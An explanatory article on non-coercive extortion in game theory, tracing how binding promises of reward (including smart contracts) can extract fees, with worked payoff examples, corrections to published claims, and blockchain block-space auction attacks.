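# Extortion by promised payment: how binding offers of reward can be used against AI agents and blockchain participants

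## How a promise to pay can work as a threat

Non-coercive extortion is a scheme from game theory for charging someone a fee to be left alone, without threatening to punish them. The extortioner demands the fee and promises that, if the target refuses, some player will receive a reward for taking a particular action. The target pays because the resulting change in play would leave them worse off than paying the fee. The scheme requires a promise that the extortioner cannot take back. Such promises have usually been hard to make, but blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep jointly with no single operator, make them easier. Researchers therefore now discuss the scheme in connection with online markets and AI agents.

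The underlying idea goes back to an older paper, *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, in which Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) analysed a seller who collects money from parties who buy nothing but fear a sale to somebody else. Their example was Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the outdated missiles, but several other countries wanted such weapons or the material in them. Ukraine agreed to disarm, and the two powers paid. In 1994 the United States gave $350 million in economic aid, $350 million towards dismantling and another $200 million. Jehiel and colleagues put Russia's cancellation of Ukrainian debt at around $900 million.

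In their model a seller owns one indivisible object. Each buyer would gain some value v from owning it, and would suffer a loss if a rival got it, the size of the loss depending on which rival. Staying away from the sale does not protect a buyer from that loss, and the seller exploits this: if one buyer refuses to take part, the object goes to the rival whose ownership would hurt that buyer most. Call this worst loss w, and call the total harm that a buyer's ownership would do to all the others h. When everyone knows these numbers, the most the seller can earn (give or take a smallest coin) is

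R = (w₁ + … + wₙ) + max(0, v₁ − h₁, …, vₙ − hₙ).

The first bracket is the sum of the worst harm each buyer could suffer from another buyer owning the object. The second term is positive only if some buyer's value for the object exceeds the total harm that buyer's ownership would cause the others. If no buyer meets that condition, the seller earns most by keeping the object and charging everyone. Suppose two rivals would each gain 5 from owning it and lose 8 if the other did. A seller who keeps it collects just under 8 from each, nearly 16 in all, while the best sale brings in about 13.

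The result holds even when the seller doesn't know the buyers' private information. Jehiel and colleagues worked through a case with two buyers, where each buyer's value for the object and the harm it would do to the other by owning it are private and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Even a buyer with no chance of getting the object pays 3/8. The seller also requires a value of at least 3/4 to sell, compared with 1/2 if ownership harmed nobody, because selling less often lets it charge more for not selling.

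The buyers would each be better off if they all boycotted the sale, since nobody would pay and the seller would keep the object. But any one buyer could then buy the object for slightly less than it is worth to him, so the boycott fails unless the buyers can pay each other to maintain it.

The Ukrainian story is modest evidence. By one estimate, a working arsenal would have cost Ukraine more than $5 billion a year, so it had a reason to disarm regardless of what anyone paid. Jehiel and colleagues claim only that their no-sale case loosely resembles what happened. Their model also makes the strong assumption that the seller can commit in advance to every branch of the procedure, including a sale to one particular buyer if another refuses. Once a buyer has refused, carrying out that threat may not be the seller's best move.

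### Games and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The game below comes from *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023). Row (he) chooses Top or Bottom, Column (she) chooses Left or Right, and each cell lists his payoff first and hers second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
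| **Top** | 4, 14 | 9, 13 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

In one interpretation, Row represents the makers of an unhealthy or polluting product and Column represents its buyers. Top means low production and Left means low consumption.

Bottom is a dominant strategy for Row because it gives him one point more than Top whatever Column does (5 rather than 4, or 10 rather than 9). Column has no dominant strategy, since Left is better for her against Top and Right is better against Bottom. But she can see that Row will play Bottom, so she plays Right, and they get 10 each. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Column would still much prefer Row to play Top.

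Now suppose the players move in turn, with Row going first, and Column announces beforehand that she will answer Top with Right and Bottom with Left. If Row believes her, he expects 9 from Top and 5 from Bottom, so he plays Top and she gets 13 instead of 10. But he has no reason to believe her, because she would do better by breaking her word whichever move he made. After Bottom, she would get 10 from Right and only 6 from Left, and after Top, she would get 14 from Left and only 13 from Right. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a prediction in which every choice would still be the best one when its turn came, including at turns that are never reached. Reasoning backwards from the last move shows that the equilibrium here is Bottom followed by Right, which gives each player the same 10 as before, so Column's announcement has no effect.

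### Why the undertaking has to bind

Column's announcement contained a threat (Left if you play Bottom) and a promise (Right if you play Top), and both failed because she would have wanted to go back on them. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) argued more generally that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Simply saying that he won't pay more than $16,000 achieves little. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows it to the seller. He would now really refuse to pay more, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

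Schelling (1980), in a later edition of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, defined a threat as an assertion that one will respond to some event in a way one would plainly prefer not to if the event occurred. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is therefore only a warning, since you would want to call them anyway. A threat needs something that compels the threatener to carry it out. This can be a limited penalty for backing out, but the penalty must exceed what the threatener would gain by doing so. If backing out would gain the threatener 2, a penalty of 1 would not make the threat credible.

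Promises need to be binding just as much as threats do. Schelling pointed out that corporations have the odd legal privilege of being open to lawsuits. A firm that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. But a promise that works has to be paid for, so making it larger than necessary wastes money, whereas the size of a threat hardly matters if it works, because it is never carried out.

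In non-coercive extortion, the extortioner's pledge is a promise to the player who would receive the reward and a threat to the target. If the target gives in, the extortioner keeps the money, so the pledge, like a threat, costs money only if it fails.

An extortioner who threatens by promising payment has to pay if the target refuses. In an example from Schelling, the threatener gains 1 if the threat succeeds and loses Y if they have to carry it out. If the threat fails with probability P, perhaps because the message went astray or the threatener misjudged the other side, its expected value is (1 − P) − PY. The threat is worth making only if P is below 1/(1 + Y). If Y is 4, a failure rate of one in five reduces the expected gain to zero. An extortioner who pledges large rewards to move small fees therefore needs to be fairly sure that the target will comply.

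After a refusal, both the extortioner and the target would like to cancel the commitment. The target can usually foresee this, so a commitment with a visible way out is weak. Schelling noticed that even the bet on the house has this weakness, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The extortioner therefore needs a device that leaves no room for negotiating a release.

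The traditional way to make such an offer binding is a deposit. In *Game Manipulators*, Ramírez and colleagues describe a version in which the party making the offer leaves the reward with a notary. The notary returns it if the target pays the fee, and otherwise hands it over under the terms of the offer. A smart contract can replace the notary, because it is a program on a blockchain that holds funds and releases them automatically when its conditions are met. For that reason, Ramírez and colleagues expect this kind of manipulation to spread more easily on blockchain platforms. In 1956, Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations had no simple, universal way to commit themselves. To reason about one, he had to invent a society in which "cross my heart" was absolutely binding. Smart contracts come fairly close to providing such a commitment for payments that a program can control.

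Two limits of the older devices also apply here. The target has to know about the commitment before choosing, or it cannot deter them. The contract can also make payment depend only on things that someone can observe. Schelling's example was the secret ballot, which prevents a briber from checking how someone voted. The briber may have to make the payment depend on who wins the election instead. Secrecy makes it harder for voters to sell their votes, but it also protects them from coercion.

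### Bribery, extortion and extortionate strategies

Four different things go by similar names in this literature. The payoff table above helps to keep most of them apart.

A *bribe* is a payment for an act that the briber wants. Suppose Column binds herself to pay Row 2 whenever he plays Top. Top now gives him 6 or 11, while Bottom gives him 5 or 10, so Top has become his dominant strategy. Column foresees this and plays Left, which leaves her with 12 after paying, 2 more than before. Row ends up with 6, including the reward, which is 4 less than he had without the offer. Ignoring the money would not help him, because if Column expects Top and plays Left, Bottom gives him only 5.

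*Coercive extortion* is the familiar crime in which the extortioner threatens to do harm directly unless paid, as in a protection racket or a ransom note. Schelling observed that purely extortionate threats are harder to make than one might think. They require an occasion and a means of communication (a racketeer cannot sell protection to someone he cannot find), and they face legal obstacles, moral objections and stubbornness.

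In *non-coercive extortion*, Column would use the same payment of 2, but she would first ask Row for a fee in return for not offering it. Row would rather pay a small fee than end up with 6. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025), in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, gave the scheme this name because the extortioner commits to a reward rather than a punishment. The extortioner can be one of the players, as here, or an outsider with no stake in the game, and the reward can go to the target or to someone else. "Non-coercive" describes only the means, since a target who pays is still worse off than without the extortion.

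The seller of nuclear weapons is a similar case, because the non-buyers fear a benefit to a rival. The main difference is that a seller normally expects the rival to pay for the goods, whereas the extortioner would lose money by carrying out the threat. But in some branches of the procedure that Jehiel and colleagues designed, the seller subsidises a buyer, though play never reaches those branches if everyone takes part.

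The *extortionate strategies* that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012 are a different matter altogether. They belong to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. Defecting is dominant, yet both players do better if both cooperate. Press and Dyson studied what happens when the same two players meet over and over. As McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Autocratic Strategies for Iterated Games with Arbitrary Action Spaces*, set out the result, one player can choose the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last round so that, whatever the opponent does, the long-run averages satisfy

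πₓ − P = χ(πᵧ − P).

Here πₓ and πᵧ are the average payoffs of the extortionate player and the opponent, P is now the payoff when both defect, and χ is the extortion factor, which is at least 1.

Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so that P is zero. One strategy with χ = 3, derived from McAvoy and Hauert's formulas, is to cooperate with probability 0.6 if the opponent cooperated in the last round and to defect otherwise. Against an opponent who always cooperates, the extortionate player averages 2.4 a round and the opponent averages 0.8. If the opponent always defects, both get nothing. The leverage comes entirely from future rounds, without outside payments or a contract. Non-coercive extortion needs only one encounter, but it requires a binding pledge.

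### The dispute

Researchers disagree about the main use of binding payments. Ramírez and colleagues (2025) treat them as a means of extortion and warn of consequences for markets, diplomacy and software agents on blockchains. Most earlier work on payments that depend on another player's action studied how players could pay each other into better outcomes, with the Prisoner's Dilemma as the standard test. The threat also may not work on anyone who does not reason backwards from the last move. In the simulations in *Game Manipulators*, agents that learned by repeated play did not always settle on the subgame perfect equilibrium, and in some of those cases an outside extortioner would have done better to offer nothing.

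## The case that promised rewards can be used to extort

The idea of an outsider profiting from other people's games is about a decade older than the term "non-coercive extortion". In *Game Mining*, Bono and Wolpert (2014) imagined a firm that watches two parties about to play a game, sells one of them a contract whose payments depend on the outcome, and makes sure the other sees the contract. Ramírez and colleagues, including Wolpert, developed the idea into a general scheme for extortion in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*.

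### Game mining

In the simplest example from Bono and Wolpert, two phone makers each choose high or low output. The little-known firm, Anonymous, prefers high output whatever its rival does. The famous one, Brandname, prefers to match Anonymous. Both therefore choose high output, which earns Anonymous $1 million and Brandname $500,000.

The miner now sells Anonymous a contract for $1.5 million. The contract pays back at least $1.5 million if Anonymous chooses low output, and at most $1.01 million if it chooses high output. Anonymous no longer has a dominant strategy. In the new equilibrium, it chooses high output about two-thirds of the time, which leaves Brandname willing to choose low output almost every time. Anonymous averages about $1.5 million and the miner about $160,000, while Brandname's average drops to about $333,000.

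This isn't extortion, because the customer gains and nobody asks the loser for anything. But Brandname would clearly have paid something to stop the contract. In another of their examples, two players bid for a single contract with the miner, and each of them would get 0 if the miner did not exist. A player whose contract wins gets 2 before paying the miner, and a player whose rival wins gets −1. Winning is therefore worth 3 to each of them, although the winner's own contract improves on the original game by only 2. The bidding drives the price up to 3, and both players end up with −1. The third unit is purely a payment to prevent the rival's contract from taking effect. (The example is fragile, because the winner gets 2 only if the loser, who has two equally good replies, happens to pick the one that suits the winner.)

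Bono and Wolpert also constructed a case where the miner profits from a promise it never has to keep. Two players would get 3 each if left alone. The miner offers each of them a contract, with these results:

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 2.01, 2.01 | 5, 2 |
| **A rejects** | 2, 5 | 3, 3 |

Each player does better by accepting, whatever the other does, so both accept and both end up worse off. The contracts raise the players' combined payoff from 6 to 10, but the miner then takes 5.98, which is more than the gain. A player who accepted alone would get 5, but only because the miner would have to pay out 3 and collect nothing. The miner can safely offer this because it knows the other player will accept too.

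Bono and Wolpert treated this as bargaining over contracts that the players sign willingly. Ramírez and colleagues dropped the bargaining. Their extortioner makes one demand and can promise the reward without the target's agreement.

### The threat and the two games that follow

The base game has two players and exactly one pure equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody chooses at random. The extortioner demands c₁ from the target and pledges that, if the target refuses, it will pay c₂ to the payee whenever the payee takes a certain action. Both amounts are positive, and the action must differ from the one the payee takes in the pure equilibrium. Everyone, including the payee, knows that the pledge is binding.

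The target then accepts or declines. If the target accepts, the two players play the Accept game, which is the base game with c₁ subtracted from the target's payoff in every cell. Because this fee is the same whatever the players do, it changes neither player's best choice, and the equilibrium stays the same. If the target declines, they play the Decline game, in which the payee's payoff rises by c₂ wherever the payee takes the named action. In either game, the players choose their actions simultaneously, as in the base game.

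The scheme therefore adds one move before the original game. The model also assumes that the other player learns whether the target paid, because otherwise that player would not know which of the two games to play.

To state the conditions, let a\* be the payee's action in the base equilibrium and b\* the other player's. Let a′ be the action that the extortioner would reward, and b′ the other player's best reply to a′. Write p(a, b) for the payee's payoff in the base game and t(a, b) for the target's. Ramírez and colleagues put two lower bounds on the pledge:

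- *Equilibrium creation:* c₂ > p(a, b′) − p(a′, b′), for every action a other than a′.
- *Equilibrium uniqueness:* c₂ > p(a\*, b\*) − p(a′, b\*).

The creation bound makes a′ the payee's best action once the other player has adjusted to it. The uniqueness bound makes the payee want to leave the old equilibrium even if the other player hasn't adjusted. Without it, refusal might simply lead both players back to where they started, and the target would have nothing to fear. The smallest pledge is the larger of the two amounts on the right-hand sides, and c₂ must be strictly above it. (In the formal statement, Ramírez and colleagues define this minimum as the supremum, or upper limit, of the pledges that work. They must mean the lower limit, which is what they use in their examples.)

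When the payee is someone else, the target pays if

t(a\*, b\*) − c₁ > t(a′, b′).

The extortioner can therefore demand any amount less than t(a\*, b\*) − t(a′, b′), the target's loss from the shift in play. If the demand equaled that loss, the target would lose the same amount either way and might refuse.

The scheme closely resembles k-implementation, in which an outside designer uses promised payments to steer players towards a chosen outcome. The extortioner makes the same kind of promise but charges for not carrying it out.

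### The Concord example

Ramírez and colleagues illustrate the threat with a game called Concord, the opposite of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player has a dominant strategy, and when both follow it, both get their best possible outcome.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

Bottom is always 2 better than Top for Row, and Right is always 2 better than Left for Column. They play Bottom and Right and get 10 each. Now an outsider tells Row: give me 2, or I will give Column 3 whenever she plays Left. If Row refuses, they face this game:

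| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 7 | 8, 6 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 11 | 10, 10 |

Left is now dominant for Column. Row still does best with Bottom, so he gets 6 and she gets 11. He therefore chooses to pay, because they then play Bottom and Right as before and he keeps 10 − 2 = 8.

Row would lose 10 − 6 = 4 if Column shifted from Right to Left, so the demand must stay below 4. Column loses 10 − 8 = 2 by playing Left when Row plays Bottom, so the pledge must exceed 2. The two bounds on the pledge are equal here because Row plays Bottom in both equilibria.

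Column does nothing wrong in this story and needs no agreement with the extortioner. She follows her own interest after Row refuses. She would like Row to refuse, since she would then get 11 instead of 10.

If the threat works, Row, Column and the extortioner end up with 8, 10 and 2, the same total of 20 as before. If it fails, they get 6, 11 and −3, a total of 14. The extortioner gains 2 if the target pays and loses 3 if the target refuses, so by Schelling's break-even rule for threats, the offer is worth making only if the chance of refusal is below 40%. With a demand of 3.5 and a pledge of 2.5, the extortioner would break even at a refusal rate of 58%. But Row would then lose only 0.5 more by refusing than by paying, and a target who dislikes paying extortioners might well accept that loss.

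### When the target would receive the reward

The stranger version of the scheme promises the reward to the target. Ramírez and colleagues change Column's payoffs so that she no longer has a dominant strategy:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 6 | 8, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

The equilibrium is still Bottom and Right, with 10 each. The outsider now demands a fee of 2 from Row. If Row refuses, the outsider will pay him 3 whenever he plays Top. Row would then get 7 from Top if Column plays Left and 11 if she plays Right, compared with 6 and 10 from Bottom, so Top would become dominant. Column would switch to Left, because against Top she gets 6 from Left and only 4 from Right. Refusing would therefore leave Row with 4 + 3 = 7. Paying the fee leaves him with 8, so he pays.

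As in the earlier bribery example, ignoring the money would not help Row, because all the damage comes from how Column acts when she expects him to take it.

If Column had a dominant strategy, she would not react, and the threat would fail. Row would switch to Top only for a reward larger than his loss from switching, so he would come out ahead. Bono and Wolpert had proved a similar limit for game mining, where a contract with one player cannot benefit both that player and the miner if the other player has a strictly dominant strategy.

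The pledge now also works against the fee, because it compensates the target for part of the harm. The condition for paying becomes

t(a\*, b\*) − c₁ > t(a′, b′) + c₂.

In the example, Row's underlying payoff would fall from 10 to 4, so the demand and the pledge together must come to less than 6. The pledge must also exceed 2, the amount Row loses by switching from Bottom to Top in either column, so the demand must always be below 4. With a pledge of 3, for example, the demand must stay below 3. By contrast, when Column was the payee, a larger pledge did not reduce the fee.

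Two of the paper's formal claims need correcting for this version. Ramírez and colleagues state that an extortioner can profit if and only if the target's base-game payoff is lower in the Decline equilibrium than in the original one. That condition is always necessary, but it is sufficient only when the payee is someone other than the target, because a small enough fee will then be worth paying. When the target is the payee, the drop in payoff must also exceed the smallest workable pledge, a requirement the paper adds in a later proposition.

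They also state that the version with the target as payee is feasible if and only if the other player has no dominant strategy. Their proof covers only the "only if" part, and the "if" part is false. Suppose Row's payoff from Top and Right is 3 instead of 8, with everything else unchanged. Column still has no dominant strategy, and Row's base-game payoff would still fall from 10 to 4. But a reward must now exceed 10 − 3 = 7 to draw Row away from Bottom. Row would therefore get more than 4 + 7 = 11 after refusing, so he would prefer to refuse.

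In two-by-two games, the exact requirement is that Row's loss, t(Bottom, Right) − t(Top, Left), exceed both lower bounds on the pledge. Subtracting each bound in turn reduces this to the condition that Row prefers Right to Left whether he plays Top or Bottom. Combined with his dominant strategy, this makes Bottom and Right his best outcome and the diagonally opposite cell, Top and Left, his worst. Ramírez and colleagues give the same diagonal pattern as their test.

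### When the extortioner is one of the players

Column can make the same threat herself. In the game above, she tells Row that unless he gives her 2, she will give him 3 whenever he plays Top. Row faces the same choice as he did with the outsider. He gets 8 if he pays and 7 if he refuses, so he pays, and Column ends up with 12 instead of 10.

Her own payoffs don't affect the equilibrium of either game. If Row refuses and plays Top, she owes him 3 whichever column she picks, so the debt gives her no reason to pick differently. But if the threat fails, she gets 6 from Top and Left and pays out 3, which leaves her with 3 instead of the 10 she could have had by keeping quiet. She risks 7 to gain 2, so the threat is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of refusal is below 2/9, or about 22%. An outsider making the same offer could accept a chance of refusal of up to 40%.

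Ramírez and colleagues require that the extortioner should prefer acceptance to refusal:

e(a\*, b\*) + c₁ > e(a′, b′) − c₂,

where e is the extortioner's payoff in the base game. Together with the target's condition, this means that c₁ + c₂ must be larger than what the extortioner would gain from the shift in play and smaller than what the target would lose. Such a sum exists only if the two players' combined payoff is higher in the base equilibrium than after the shift. In the example, the combined payoffs are 20 and 10, and since Column would lose from the shift herself, any positive fee satisfies her condition. The fee must still be below 3 for Row to pay it.

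This condition compares acceptance with refusal, but doesn't consider whether making the threat is better than staying silent. That matters in practice because some inside extortioners lose nothing by making a threat, even if it is refused. In the game from *Game Manipulators* about low and high production, Ramírez and colleagues let Column demand 3 and pledge the same 2 as in the bribery example. She gets 13 if Row pays, and even a refusal leaves her better off than making no offer. In a game that already gives both players their best outcome, a refusal cannot leave the inside extortioner better off than staying silent.

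### How many games are exposed

Ramírez and colleagues calculate that in 56.25% of all two-by-two games, the target can be extorted through a promise to pay the other player, and in about 16.7%, through a promise to pay the target. They read these shares off a chart that sorts the games by the order of their payoffs. A short count gives the same numbers.

If each player ranks the four outcomes from best to worst, with no ties, there are 24 possible rankings for each player and 576 possible games. Row has a dominant strategy if the same action is better for him whichever action Column takes. This is true in half of his rankings, and the same goes for Column. In a quarter of the games, therefore, neither player has a dominant strategy. These games have either two pure equilibria or none, and the theory doesn't cover them. The other three-quarters have exactly one pure equilibrium.

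Suppose Row is the target and Column the payee in one of those games. The pledge moves Column to her other action, and Row then gives his best reply. Row's best outcome must be his best reply to one of Column's two actions, so it is equally likely to lie at the old equilibrium or the new one. He is exposed if it lies at the old one, because the shift then hurts him; otherwise he would welcome the pledge. Each player is exposed with probability 1/2, independently of the other, so at least one is exposed with probability 3/4. The overall share is 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, or 56.25%, which is 324 of the 576 games.

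When the target is the payee, exactly one player must have a dominant strategy, as happens in half of the games, and that player is the only possible target. Six rankings of the four outcomes are consistent with a given dominant strategy, and only two of them put the equilibrium first and the diagonally opposite outcome last. The share of games that qualify is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, or 96 of the 576. If the extortioner is a player, the share is smaller, but rankings alone are not enough to calculate it because it depends on the sizes of the payoffs.

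Games in which both players get their best outcome in equilibrium are the most exposed to this threat. A player who already gets their best outcome can only lose if play moves elsewhere, so they will pay something to prevent that, and in these games the extortioner can target either player. Such games make up a quarter of those with a single equilibrium, or 18.75% of all 576. The Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard test case for payments between players, is immune because neither player gets their best outcome in equilibrium, and paying one player to cooperate would benefit the other.

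Ramírez and colleagues conclude that efficient equilibria need protection. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) cites a related result by Jackson and Wilkie, who found that players can lose an efficient equilibrium once they can commit to payments. Successful extortion is milder in one respect, because the target pays to preserve the efficient equilibrium. The harm to the players as a group comes from failed threats and from what they spend to avoid extortioners.

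The percentages describe games drawn at random, with every ranking equally likely and each player's ranking independent of the other's. Nobody has measured how often real interactions have the exposed pattern, and the frequency would depend heavily on how far the parties' interests coincide. If their interests are strictly opposed, one player's best outcome is the other's worst, so the other player would move away from it. That outcome therefore can't be an equilibrium, and no such game is exposed. If both players rank the outcomes identically, their shared favourite is always an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium in two-thirds of these games, and both players are exposed in all of those. The 56.25% figure applies when interests are unrelated, and there is no particular reason to expect that of firms in a market or software agents on the same platform.

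The excluded quarter of games isn't safe either. In a coordination game, for instance, both players may have settled on the better of two equilibria. A large enough pledge makes the other action dominant for one player and moves both to the worse equilibrium. Ramírez and colleagues set such games aside because multiple equilibria make it hard to predict what the players would do without the pledge. Of the games their theory covers, 75% are exposed.

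### Mixed equilibria in larger games

The argument that the target will pay depends on refusal having one predictable result. The bounds on the pledge guarantee that the Decline game has a single pure equilibrium. Ramírez and colleagues prove only that the old equilibrium disappears, but the rest follows easily. Raising the payoff of one action cannot make a different action a best reply, so the pledge creates no pure equilibrium that lacks the named action. The only pure equilibrium that includes the named action pairs a′ with b′.

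Players can also choose at random, and the proof does not rule out a mixed equilibrium, in which at least one of them does so. This makes no difference in two-by-two games without ties. Either the other player already had a dominant strategy, or the pledge gives the payee one, and in both cases only one equilibrium of any kind remains. With three actions each, it can make all the difference:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
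|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 3 | 0, 1 | 11, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 3 | 3, 1 | 9, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 3 | 2, 1 | 10, 8 |

Column never plays Centre, because Left always gives her 2 more. Once Centre is ruled out, Top is Row's best action in both remaining columns, and Column's best response to Top is Left. Top and Left is therefore the only equilibrium, pure or mixed, with payoffs of 5 and 3.

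Now an extortioner threatens Row with a pledge of 3 to Column for playing Centre. The pledge satisfies both bounds, which require more than 2. With it, Column gets 4 from Centre in every row. The only pure equilibrium of the Decline game is then Middle and Centre, where Row gets 3, so by the formula he should pay any fee below 2.

But suppose that after a refusal Row tosses a coin to choose between Middle and Bottom, and Column tosses one to choose between Centre and Right. Row then averages 6 from either Middle or Bottom, against 5.5 from Top. Column averages 4 from either Centre or Right, against 3 from Left. Neither can do better by changing, so this is an equilibrium too, and it gives Row 6, which is more than the 5 he had before anyone threatened him. If he expected this equilibrium, he would refuse to pay anything.

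Ramírez and colleagues assume, in their theorem on when the target pays, that the Accept and Decline games each have only one equilibrium. The theorem is correct if that assumption includes mixed equilibria. But in larger games, an extortioner who checks only the two bounds on the pledge hasn't checked the assumption. Ramírez and colleagues considered only pure strategies, partly because an extortioner would want to avoid this sort of uncertainty, and partly because researchers still disagree about whether anyone can credibly commit to acting at random.

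### Assumptions about the players

The theory assumes that the players are self-interested and rational, that each knows the others are rational, knows that they know it, and so on. Ramírez and colleagues acknowledge that the results may differ for players who reason less well, care about others or lack information. In the Concord example, small departures from these assumptions are enough to make the threat fail. Row loses only 2 by refusing instead of paying, so he refuses if punishing the extortioner, or doing Column a favour, is worth more than that to him.

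Ignorance can be just as damaging to the extortioner. If Row really gets 9 and not 6 from Bottom and Left, the shift in play would cost him only 1, so he refuses to pay 2 and the extortioner owes Column 3. An extortioner who threatens with a reward has to know how two people will respond to it. A coercive extortioner has less to work out because, as Ramírez and colleagues point out, a punishment need not depend on anyone's action in the game, so it succeeds whenever it is larger than the fee.

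The formal analysis covers only two players. With more players, the extortioner might have to make the reward depend on what several people do, an extension that Ramírez and colleagues mention but don't work out. They also leave for later the possibility that players refuse the reward, that several extortioners compete, or that the target makes a counter-offer. The extortioner must also be able to see the base game early enough to commit to a payment before play begins. Ramírez and colleagues argue that real interactions often meet this requirement, and that individuals, organisations and states may therefore be alarmingly susceptible. Their argument is based on the model, and they don't document a case in which anyone paid such a fee.

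Bono and Wolpert were more puzzled by the absence of cases. They asked why, if basic game theory allows game mining, no firms are doing it and wreaking havoc on real markets. They doubted that the payoffs in real games rule it out, because their own examples of vulnerable games were so varied. They suggested that the calculations may be too difficult, the time too short or the information too poor, that players may be too uncertain about each other, or that the law might forbid it. They did not test any of these explanations. Difficult calculations and a lack of time would matter much less to a program than to a person.

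## The case that smart contracts make such commitments practical

A program can make the commitment as well as do the calculations. On a blockchain such as Ethereum, anyone can deploy a smart contract without asking permission, and everyone else can inspect its code and funds. In *Game theory on the blockchain*, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) worked out how a game changes when its players can deploy contracts before it begins.

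### A contract as a move that removes options

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach model a game as a tree in which each branching point belongs to one player, who picks a branch, and each endpoint lists everyone's payoffs. A smart contract matters to the other players only because it rules out some of its owner's later choices, however complicated its code. The model therefore represents a contract as a *cut*, which removes some of the owner's branches. A cut must leave at least one option at each point, and if the owner can't tell two points apart, the cut must remove the same options at both. Giving a player a contract means adding a move at the top of the tree, where that player chooses one of the possible cuts.

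*Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates the effect with a coin and a nuclear weapon. Bob has a coin worth 1, which he can keep or give to Alice. If he keeps it, Alice can set off the weapon and destroy them both. Bob knows she would rather not, so he keeps the coin, and she gets 0.

With a contract move, Alice can remove nothing, remove the option of using the weapon, or remove the option of not using it. If she removes the option of not using it, Bob has to give her the coin or be destroyed, so he gives it to her. This is Stackelberg leadership, named after an economist who in 1934 described a dominant firm that commits first and a rival that responds. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach proved that giving one player a contract always has the same effect as making that player the Stackelberg leader.

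If Alice instead has to decide about the weapon before Bob decides about the coin, one contract no longer helps her, because her action can't depend on what Bob does later. But if Bob can also make a contract after hers, she can commit to using the weapon unless his contract removes his option of keeping the coin. Bob can then survive only by binding himself to give the coin away. Being able to commit leaves him worse off, because without a contract he would have kept the coin. Economists call this a reverse Stackelberg game, in which the leader announces how its action will depend on the follower's. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach showed that, with two players, two contracts made in order are equivalent to such a game.

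Having the first contract move is never a disadvantage in this model, because the player can always choose the cut that removes nothing.

A promise of payment also fits the model if a final move is added in which the extortioner either pays the reward or keeps the money. The contract removes the option to keep the money when the target has refused and the payee has taken the named action.

### An attack on the auction for block space

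Landis and Schwartzbach applied the model to how blockchains sell space. A block holds a limited number of transactions, so users attach tips, and the miner who assembles the block (on Ethereum, now a validator) includes the transactions with the highest tips. This is a first-price auction, because each winner pays their own bid.

Suppose three users compete for two slots. A slot is worth 6 to User 1, 8 to User 2 and 14 to User 3, and everyone knows these values. Users 2 and 3 each bid just over 6, which is enough to beat User 1, and the miner collects about 12.

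User 3 now deploys the first contract. If the other two commit to bidding one unit of the smallest coin, User 3 will bid two units. If either refuses, User 3 will bid just over 6 as usual. If both commit, User 3 is sure of a slot and the miner chooses between the other two at random. Both comply because they expect to gain more than in the ordinary auction. User 1 gets an even chance of a slot worth 6 instead of nothing, and User 2 gets an even chance of a slot worth 8 instead of a certain gain of 2.

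User 1 could also lead the attack by threatening to bid just over 8, even though a slot is worth only 6 to User 1. Carrying out this threat would cost User 1 about 2. It would also leave User 2 with nothing, and User 3 would have to pay 8 and keep only 6. User 3 therefore accepts a lottery ticket worth 7. The payoffs, ignoring the smallest coins, are:

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Miner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
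| **Ordinary auction** | 0 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| **User 3 leads** | 3 | 4 | 14 | 0 |
| **User 1 leads** | 6 | 4 | 7 | 0 |

User 3 loses 1 when User 1 leads, and a user also loses in one of Landis and Schwartzbach's own examples, contrary to their claim that everyone except the miner gains. They reason that any user could insist on returning to the auction, but a user who refuses returns to a worse auction than the original, because the leader has promised to bid more. The attack also reduces the total, from 22 to 21 or 17, because a slot may go to someone who values it less. Landis and Schwartzbach's suggestion that lotteries might be a better way to allocate block space rests on a welfare measure that counts only the users.

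When User 3 leads, the other two users' commitments matter most. Either would prefer to bid slightly more and escape the lottery, so their low bids must be binding. The punishment also depends on the users who would normally lose. In the formal version of the contract, a user whose value is too low to win bids 0 if someone refuses. If User 1 has already committed to that, User 2 can refuse and take the second slot for almost nothing. To prevent this, User 1's contract would have to bid the full 6 after a refusal.

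### When the auction attack works

Let there be n users and m slots, with n larger than m. The leader reserves k slots, one for itself and the others for the users with the highest values, who would otherwise refuse. The remaining n − k users enter a lottery for m − k slots. A user with value v expects v(m − k)/(n − k) from the lottery and v − w from the auction, where w is the highest value that would lose the auction. The user therefore prefers the lottery if

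v/w < (n − k)/(n − m).

In the example where User 3 leads, User 2's ratio of 8/6 is below the limit of 2, so the attack works. It fails if some users remaining in the lottery value a slot far more than others.

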